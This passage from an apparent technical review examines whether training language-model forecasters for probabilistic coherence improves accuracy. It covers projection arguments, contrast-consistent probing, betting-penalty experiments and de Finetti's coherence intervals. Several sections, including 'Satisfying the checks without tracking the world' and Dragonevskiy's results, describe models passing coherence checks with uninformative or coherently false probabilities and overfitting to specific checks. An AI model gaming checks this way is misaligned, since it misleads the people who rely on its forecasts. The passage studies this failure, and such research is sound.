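At (0.6, 0.6) the coherence loss is 0.04, and gradient descent lowers both forecasts. Once they sum to 1, the loss and its gradient are zero and training stops. The pairs (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have zero coherence loss, but if the event's true probability is 0.9, their expected total Brier losses are 0.18, 0.50 and 1.80.

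Any other measure of incoherence, including the arbitrage profit, has the same flaw. It is at its minimum for every coherent set of forecasts, so training on it can't move a model from an invented coherent set to a true one.

Where training stops depends on how the weights affect the forecasts. If training could adjust the two forecasts directly, they would fall equally from 0.6 and stop at (0.5, 0.5), which is the projection. In a real model, a change in the weights may move one forecast much more than the other. Suppose each step moves the event's forecast nine times as far as the negation's. The forecasts then fall by 0.18 and 0.02, and training stops at (0.42, 0.58). If the event happens, the total Brier loss rises from 0.52 to 0.67.

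### A small penalty for moving

Adding a penalty for leaving the starting forecasts solves this problem. For the same pair, the combined loss is

$$(x+y-1)^2+\lambda\left[(x-0.6)^2+(y-0.6)^2\right],$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is above zero, the minimum is at *x* = *y* = (1 + 0.6λ)/(2 + λ).

| λ | Forecasts with the lowest combined loss | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.533, 0.533) | 0.502 |
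| 0.1 | (0.505, 0.505) | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | (0.5005, 0.5005) | 0.500 |
| 0 | Any pair that sums to 1 | Anything from 0 to 2 |

As λ shrinks, the solution approaches the projection, (0.5, 0.5), and a lower total Brier loss is again guaranteed, but not when λ is exactly zero.

The argument works for any group of questions with a convex coherent region. If *p* is the starting forecasts and *q* is their projection onto that region, then the combined loss of *q* is λ‖*q* − *p*‖², because *q* is coherent. The best solution can't have a higher combined loss, so it is no further from *p* than *q* is, and its coherence loss is at most λ‖*q* − *p*‖², which goes to zero as λ does. In the limit, the solution must therefore be *q*, the only coherent set of forecasts at least that close to *p*.

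The result covers only the questions used in training and assumes that the model can reach the minimum. It also means that training leaves whatever error the projection would have left. Mohri and colleagues prove a related guarantee for models that should give the same answers to equivalent prompts, using a training loss that penalizes both incoherence and distance from the starting model. Their results are theoretical, and the main one assumes that the ideal model they compare against is coherent.

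They also calculate how far the ideal model can depart from coherence before the guarantee fails. With squared distance as the measure, the ideal model must be less than half as far from coherence as the starting model. Suppose a developer wrongly treats "Will the bill pass the Senate?" and "Will the bill become law?" as the same question, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Training for agreement would move both to 0.5. This lowers the total squared error if the true probabilities differ by less than 0.2, and raises it if they differ by more.

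### Satisfying the checks without tracking the world

If training neither scores forecasts against outcomes nor penalizes changing them, a capable system could pass every coherence check with uninformative probabilities, or with answers that all follow from one false account of the world. Greater ability would help it stay consistent with that account across more questions.

A less capable system might only learn to pass the checks used in training. Paleka and colleagues warn that natural ways of improving consistency tend to overfit to specific checks, as happened with their ArbitrageForecaster. Andrews suggests an adversarial alternative, in which a second model generates new problems based on the first model's performance so far. He would also ask each question in several wordings and penalise any disagreement between the answers.

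A changing set of checks is harder for a forecaster to memorize. But an adversary that bets only on logical relations between forecasts can't make a guaranteed profit from forecasts that are inaccurate but coherent, however well it chooses its questions.

### An earlier search for truth through consistency

Researchers encountered this problem before they began training forecasters for coherence. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to use consistency to extract knowledge from a language model. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in the space of these lists that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels that showed which statements were true.

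They turned each question into two statements, one answering it "yes" and the other "no". A simple classifier, called a probe, then gave each statement a probability. With *a* for the "yes" statement and *b* for the "no" statement, the search minimised

$$(a+b-1)^2+\min(a,b)^2.$$

The first term is the coherence loss for a negation. With this term alone, the probe could assign 0.5 to every statement without penalty. The second term adds 0.25 to the loss for a pair of statements that both get 0.5, and the total is zero only when one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0.

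The loss does not determine which statement should get the 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the minimum loss by tracking an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of the questions. A probe could give 1 to the "yes" statement for every question that mentions Paris, 0 to the "yes" statement for every other question, and the opposite values to the "no" statements. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs would not depend on which statements are true.

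They also showed that this happens in practice. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and the search often found the direction that separated the two words instead of the direction for the correct answer.

Burns and colleagues had nevertheless got answers that were about 4% more accurate, on average, than the answers the models gave when asked directly. Both findings can hold because many directions have a low loss, so the search tends to find whichever is most prominent in the model, and sometimes that direction corresponds to the truth.

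The term that discourages answers of 50% would be a poor addition to a forecaster's training, because it also penalises justified uncertainty. Correct forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, while certainty in either outcome has a loss of zero.

### A model trained against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's experiments began from an argument that ordinary language-model training leaves contradictions in a model's probabilities. Suppose half of authors assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally in 60% of their texts, and those who deny it do so in 40%. A model that imitates this writing perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell it at 0.6 and keep 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. Training on more text would not remove the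 contradiction, because the model already imitates the writing perfectly.

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and treated the probability it gave to an affirmative answer as its forecast. One version was trained only to answer factual questions correctly. The other received the same training plus a penalty equal to the profit that a bettor could guarantee against it. The bettor could combine bets on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement asked in two formats, such as yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English.

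A second experiment gave the betting penalty less weight and added a third component, an *anchor*, which is a Brier loss on the statements and negations whose truth was known. The table shows averages over the runs. "Chain questions" require the model to combine facts in the prompt, such as inferring from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" that A is taller than C.

| Training | Runs | Arbitrage profit on negations | Facts right | Chain questions right |
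|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| First experiment: facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and betting penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, betting penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

On average, the betting penalty in the first experiment almost eliminated incoherence but lowered accuracy. But one run was coherent and as accurate as the version trained only on facts, getting 86% of facts and 98% of chain questions right, while two others did no better than guessing on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which every probability was about 0.5 and another in which the probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

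This happened even though the model was learning correct answers to factual questions throughout, so the experiment does not test coherence training alone. Without those answers, there would have been even less to prevent a collapse.

The anchor appears to have solved most of the problem. Eight of the ten runs in the second experiment passed a stability test, and one of the other two failed only narrowly. But the second experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the best version, judged partly by its accuracy on facts it had not trained on. This selection could have discarded some versions that had collapsed, so the anchor may not account for all of the improvement.

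Accuracy also depended on the balance between the losses. When Dragonevskiy copied the settings to a model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs got only 51% of the facts right. Four further runs, with either a weaker betting penalty or a stronger anchor, avoided this drop in accuracy.

Dragonevskiy also tested an adversary that had to find profitable bets itself. A small neural network divided its stake among eight unlabeled bets, four genuine and four decoys based on false logical relations. It learned to put about 75% of the stake on genuine bets, up from about 50%. Training against it reduced the model's incoherence about as much as training against the exact bettor had, and the model got 84% of the facts right. The model scored only 74% on the chain questions, so choosing better bets did not prevent accuracy from falling elsewhere.

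Comparing a model's certainty about real and invented content can reveal some empty coherence without anyone knowing the answers. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model already had a median arbitrage profit of almost zero on most kinds of check, but it was close to certain of nearly everything, including statements about invented people and places. No one could know whether those statements were true, so its certainty about them was baseless. SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different developer, was much less certain about invented content than about real content. However, a model could pass this test and still be wrong about the real world.

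Dragonevskiy's results come from a single-author preprint that has not had external peer review. They are reasonable evidence that training can produce coherent fabrication in small models answering yes-or-no questions about known facts. Forecasting systems are usually much larger, and they often read the news before answering, which might keep their answers closer to the truth.

### Coherence training without accuracy results

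Matta and colleagues' training method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalises a model for Dutch books built from four templates of logically related questions. They report that it improved coherence more than training on the Brier loss did, both on data like the training data and on different data.

They conclude from this that training against violations of the probability laws works better than training on labelled answers alone. The comparison supports that conclusion only for coherence, which their method trains directly and the Brier loss does not. They report no corresponding gain in accuracy. Accuracy is the most important comparison, because Dragonevskiy's first experiment showed that a model can collapse while its coherence score improves.

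Andrews proposes a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit but doesn't train a model with it. He intends it for measurement and as an addition to other training signals, not as a goal by itself. That fits the theory, since a coherence penalty needs either outcomes or a starting model worth staying close to. Yuan and colleagues used both in the mixed loss described earlier.

### Training on outcomes instead

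Even if training for coherence doesn't reliably improve accuracy, training for accuracy might improve coherence. As a forecaster's errors shrink to zero, its forecasts must become coherent, because any incoherence puts a lower limit on error.

Andrews cites an experiment that tested this. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, but not coherence.

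The trained model was more accurate and better calibrated on new questions from May to August 2025. Chandak and colleagues then ran the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues on questions that resolve by 2028. The table shows the average logarithmic arbitrage measure before and after training. Lower values mean more coherent forecasts.

| Check | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
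| CONSEQUENCE | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| BUT | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| ANDOR | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| COND | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| OR | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| CONDCOND | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| NEGATION | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Incoherence fell on nine of the ten checks. The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, but the ten detailed results average 15%. On the frequentist measure, the average improvement was 4%, and the OR check got 28% worse.

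COND and CONDCOND were the two checks that best tracked accuracy when Paleka and colleagues compared different models, but they were among those that improved least. So a check that helps to rank models may not show an improvement in a single model.

The forecasts became less coherent on negation, the simplest relation. The average violation was about as bad as giving 0.60 to both an event and its negation before training, and 0.62 to both afterwards. Chandak and colleagues don't explain the change, but training on outcomes can easily have this effect if it covers only one side of a pair. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.4 to its negation, and the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If training corrects the first forecast to 0.8 and leaves the second at 0.4, the total squared error halves, from 0.08 to 0.04, but the forecasts now sum to 1.2.

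Dragonevskiy found a similar pattern. Training on facts alone raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 86%, but also raised the arbitrage profit on negations from 0.237 to 0.331. In a later test, he removed the betting penalty but kept the anchor, which scores both a statement and its negation against the truth. The arbitrage profit on negations was then 0.118, compared with 0.282 for training on facts alone. The anchor did not make the model's answers more consistent across the two question formats; only the betting penalty did.

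## Can coherence carry accuracy from questions that resolve to questions that have not?

Coherence can carry accuracy from one question to another, but only as far as the two are logically related. If some of a forecaster's probabilities are known to be good, the laws of probability limit the probabilities it can coherently assign to other events. These limits may leave almost no room for error or allow any probability from 0 to 1.

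A probability might deserve trust because it comes from a heavily traded market, a long historical record, or a forecaster who has done well on many similar questions. It is hard to know how much we can infer from such *trusted* probabilities about events that nobody can check yet, especially distant ones.

### The fundamental theorem of probability

In the nineteenth century, George Boole described the aim of probability theory as finding the probability of one event from the probabilities of others. De Finetti showed that the coherent values for the new event form an interval, which may be a single point, and he called this result the fundamental theorem of probability. If the starting probabilities are incoherent, the new event has no coherent value. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a short proof of the theorem.

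Usually, many distributions over the atoms match the starting probabilities. One gives the new event its lowest possible probability, and another gives it its highest. Any weighted average of these two also matches the starting probabilities. Changing the weights can give the new event any probability between the lowest and the highest, so every value in that range is coherent.

Two linear programs find the ends of the interval. With π*ⱼ* for the weight on atom *j*, and the same table *M* and probabilities *p* as in the arbitrage profit, they minimise and then maximise

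$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new event}}\pi_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\,\pi_j=p_i,\quad \sum_j\pi_j=1,\quad \pi_j\ge 0.$$

Suppose the new event is that A and B both happen. The table shows the weights that give the lowest and highest answers, first when A and B each have probability 0.9, then when each has probability 0.5.

| Atom | Each at 0.9, lowest | Each at 0.9, highest | Each at 0.5, lowest | Each at 0.5, highest |
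|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | **0.8** | **0.9** | **0** | **0.5** |
| Only A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method also works when the answer is less obvious. In *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2017) take two events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and ask how likely it is that either both happen or neither does. The coherent answers range from 0.10 to 0.50.

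### What the width of the interval measures

If the trusted probabilities are right, the true probability of the new event lies in the interval that coherence allows, so any coherent answer is wrong by at most the interval's width. If two events each have probability 0.9, a coherent forecast that both will happen can be off by at most 0.1, but if each has probability 0.5, it can be off by as much as 0.5. Coherence therefore carries over more accuracy when the interval is narrower.

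Given the probabilities of A and B, coherence limits the probability that both happen to an interval. The width of that interval is the smallest of four numbers: the two probabilities and their distances from 1. The interval is therefore narrow if either event is nearly certain. If A has a probability of 0.98 and B has a probability of 0.5, the probability of both must lie between 0.48 and 0.50.

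*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) points out that de Finetti didn't say how to pick a value within the interval. The midpoint halves the largest possible error compared with choosing an endpoint, but the theorem gives no reason to think it more likely to be right than any other value. Additional trusted forecasts can narrow the interval. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5 and a trusted forecast gives "at least one of them" 0.7, the probability of both must be exactly 0.3.

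People often get a single answer by assuming that events are independent, which would give 0.81 for the two events at 0.9. Coherence alone doesn't justify that assumption, which is a claim about the world. Capotorti and colleagues study the diagnosis of asbestosis, a lung disease, where the official standard requires at least two of three specialists to find it on an X-ray. An earlier analysis had assumed that the specialists' decisions were independent for patients with the same true condition. If each specialist detects 80% of real cases, the majority would detect about 90% under independence, but could detect anything from 70% to 100% without it. The majority can detect fewer cases than a single specialist because all three specialists might detect the same 70% of cases, with only one of them detecting each of the rest.

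Errors in the trusted numbers also carry over, and they can add up. If ten events each have a trusted probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten happen lies between 0.90 and 0.99. If the correct figure for each event is 0.97, the interval should have been 0.70 to 0.97. An error of 0.02 in each forecast has made the bottom of the interval too high by 0.20. One remedy is to enter a range for each trusted probability instead of a single number. *The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman, 1990) extends the theorem to allow this. If the probabilities of A and B each lie between 0.85 and 0.95, the probability that both happen lies between 0.70 and 0.95.

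### Holding a trusted forecast fixed

When a trusted forecast conflicts with an untrusted one, it makes sense to change only the untrusted one. Suppose a reliable market gives a probability of 0.40 for a win by at least 1%, and an untrusted forecast gives 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. To be coherent with the market, the second forecast can be at most 0.40, so it is lowered to 0.40 and the market's forecast stays the same. Ordinary projection would instead change both to 0.45.

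The table compares the total squared error of each choice under three possible pairs of true probabilities.

| True probabilities | No change (0.40, 0.50) | Ordinary projection (0.45, 0.45) | Hold the first fixed (0.40, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30) | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| (0.50, 0.40) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

In the first row the trusted forecast is exactly right, and holding it fixed works best. In the other two rows it is too low by 0.10. Holding it fixed improves on the original forecasts in the second row, but doubles their error in the third, because it lowers a correct forecast to match a wrong one. For this pair, holding the first forecast fixed is sure to do at least as well as ordinary projection if the true probability of a win by at least 1% is no higher than 0.425.

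The guarantee is also weaker than the one for ordinary projection, because it covers only the expected total Brier loss. The coherent forecast sets that contain the trusted number form a convex region. If the number is exactly right, the true probabilities lie in that region, so moving to its nearest point lowers the expected loss. The loss can still rise in a particular outcome, because every outcome gives the trusted event a value of 0 or 1 rather than 0.40 and so lies outside the region. If the candidate wins by at least 5%, for example, the loss rises from 0.61 to 0.72.

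A compromise is to give the more reliable forecast more weight without holding it fixed. Suppose the 1% forecast has a typical error of 0.05 and the 5% forecast 0.10. Weighting each by one over its squared error gives the first forecast four times the weight of the second, and the projection becomes (0.42, 0.42). This method needs a rough estimate of the errors, which usually requires outcomes for similar questions.

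### Training on one question and improving another

In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy carried over to questions whose outcomes were not used in training. They trained a model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, using outcomes only for the original questions and not for the generated ones. On the test questions, the Brier loss for the generated negations still fell by 20%, from 0.1765 to about 0.141, close to the trained model's loss of 0.1375 on the originals.

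The percentage gain was larger for the negations than for the originals partly because GPT-5.1's forecasts for the negations were worse to begin with. Accuracy also carries over most easily to a negation, because the probability of an event determines the probability of its negation. For the rival outcomes and nested questions, coherence usually allows a range of probabilities. Most of those questions have no recorded outcome, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasts for them improved as much.

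### From near events to distant ones

Near and distant questions are logically linked when they ask about the same event with different deadlines. If a trusted market gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027, its chance of happening by the end of 2036 must be at least 30%. This leaves a narrow range for the later forecast only if the event is very likely to happen soon. If the event has a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2027, any forecast of 2% or more for 2036 is coherent.

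When the earlier question resolves, its probability becomes 0 or 1. If the event has happened by 2027, the question about 2036 is settled too. If it hasn't, any probability from 0 to 1 is coherent for 2036. In general, an outcome rules out some atoms, but coherence doesn't determine how to divide the probability among those that remain.

Two questions from the benchmark that Paleka and colleagues built for 2028 show how much the links vary. One, written as if in October 2024, is whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before January 2028. If those years have to be 2025, 2026 and 2027, then a trusted probability of 0.05 that growth reaches 3% in 2025 would cap the answer at 0.05. The other is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. It's much harder to think of an earlier event that would logically require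 such a referendum or rule it out.

Conditional forecasts can connect events that have no such link. *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) gives a version of the fundamental theorem for these forecasts, and the coherent values again form an interval. Suppose we trust a forecast that a carbon tax has a 90% chance of passing this year, and a forecaster gives a 60% chance that emissions will halve by 2036 if it passes. The overall chance of emissions halving must then be between 54% and 64%.

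This interval depends mostly on the 60%, which is itself a forecast about 2036. If the correct conditional probability is 40%, the interval should be 36% to 46%, and every value in the original interval is wrong, however good the forecast about this year's tax is.

Trusting the 60% because the forecaster has an excellent record on questions about the next few months could be sensible, but it assumes that skill at short-range forecasting extends to long-range forecasting. Coherence can't establish this, because a forecaster's probabilities can all be coherent with one another even if only the short-range ones are accurate.

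### Coherence tests on distant questions

The 2028 benchmark has 3,000 groups of related questions, 300 for each of the ten checks, built from 900 questions that a language model wrote. Paleka and colleagues tested only one forecaster on it, GPT-4o with written reasoning, which failed 66% of the COND checks and 49% of the NEGATION checks, but only 7% of the CONSEQUENCE checks, which cover cases where one event implies another. They describe these measurements as the best available proxy for comparing models' long-term forecasting ability, but warn that "many caveats apply". Results from one forecaster can't be used to compare models, and nobody can calculate the benchmark's full Brier loss before 2028.

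Andrews and Sarkar looked further ahead with their stock questions. The table shows the mean arbitrage profit per unit staked at each horizon.

| Day of the return | Mean arbitrage profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| After 2 years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| After 5 years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| After 10 years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

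The distant forecasts were three to four times as incoherent as the next-day forecasts, but incoherence did not keep rising between two years and ten. The jump may be due to the wording of the long-range prompts, which added several instructions, such as to assume that the stock would still be listed. In other experiments, Andrews and Sarkar found that even irrelevant additions to a prompt can make forecasts much less coherent.

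These questions also test very little foresight about the coming decade, because each is about a stock's return on a single day, not its total return over the years before. A forecaster could answer reasonably well from how often stocks have had large and small daily moves, without any view of what the company or the economy will look like in 2035.

### Is consistency the best signal for decade-long questions?

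FutureSearch makes the boldest claim about long horizons. It says "we think consistency is the best signal available today" for choosing which agents to trust on questions that take too long to grade. It argues that its measure needs only a set of related forecasts, so it applies equally to 30-day and 30-year questions. But it says it would not put decade-long trust in any single number.

FutureSearch explains that testing models on old questions can't replace waiting for forecasts this far ahead to resolve, because every current model learned about the past ten years in training.

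People can calculate the measure at any horizon, as FutureSearch says, but the evidence that it predicts accuracy comes from short-range questions. FutureSearch's own questions resolved within weeks or months, those of Paleka and colleagues resolved over one summer, and Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts of the next day's return.

The relationship between coherence and accuracy could weaken as the horizon grows. Suppose a forecaster assumes that an economy will grow by 3% a year, and it grows by 1%. The forecaster will overestimate the size of the economy by 2% after one year and by 22% after ten. If all its forecasts follow from the same assumption, they will be equally coherent at both horizons but much less accurate at the longer one. But recent news helps less with a ten-year question, so careful reasoning about how events fit together might matter more. Short-range results can't show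 which effect is larger.

Calling consistency the *best* signal also requires comparing it with other signals. An obvious one is the agent's accuracy on resolved questions, which FutureSearch can measure directly and used to show that its consistency measure works. It reports no evidence that consistency predicts long-range accuracy better than short-range accuracy does.

The correlation between consistency and short-range accuracy leaves wide uncertainty about whether consistency predicts accuracy on decade-long forecasts. Suppose consistency has a correlation of 0.85 with short-range accuracy, as FutureSearch found, and short-range accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with long-range accuracy, a figure chosen only for illustration. The correlation between consistency and long-range accuracy could then be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.88, which runs from essentially no relationship to a very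 strong one.

Existing human forecasts might allow a test before current AI systems' ten-year forecasts resolve. According to FutureSearch, the forecasting platform Metaculus has scored about 12,000 questions in its decade of operation. If enough of them stayed open for years, researchers could check whether the people whose early forecasts were most coherent were also the most accurate. For AI systems, Paleka and colleagues have published GPT-4o's forecasts for 2028, which anyone can score once the questions resolve. Comparing models would require recording many more systems' answers to the same questions before then.
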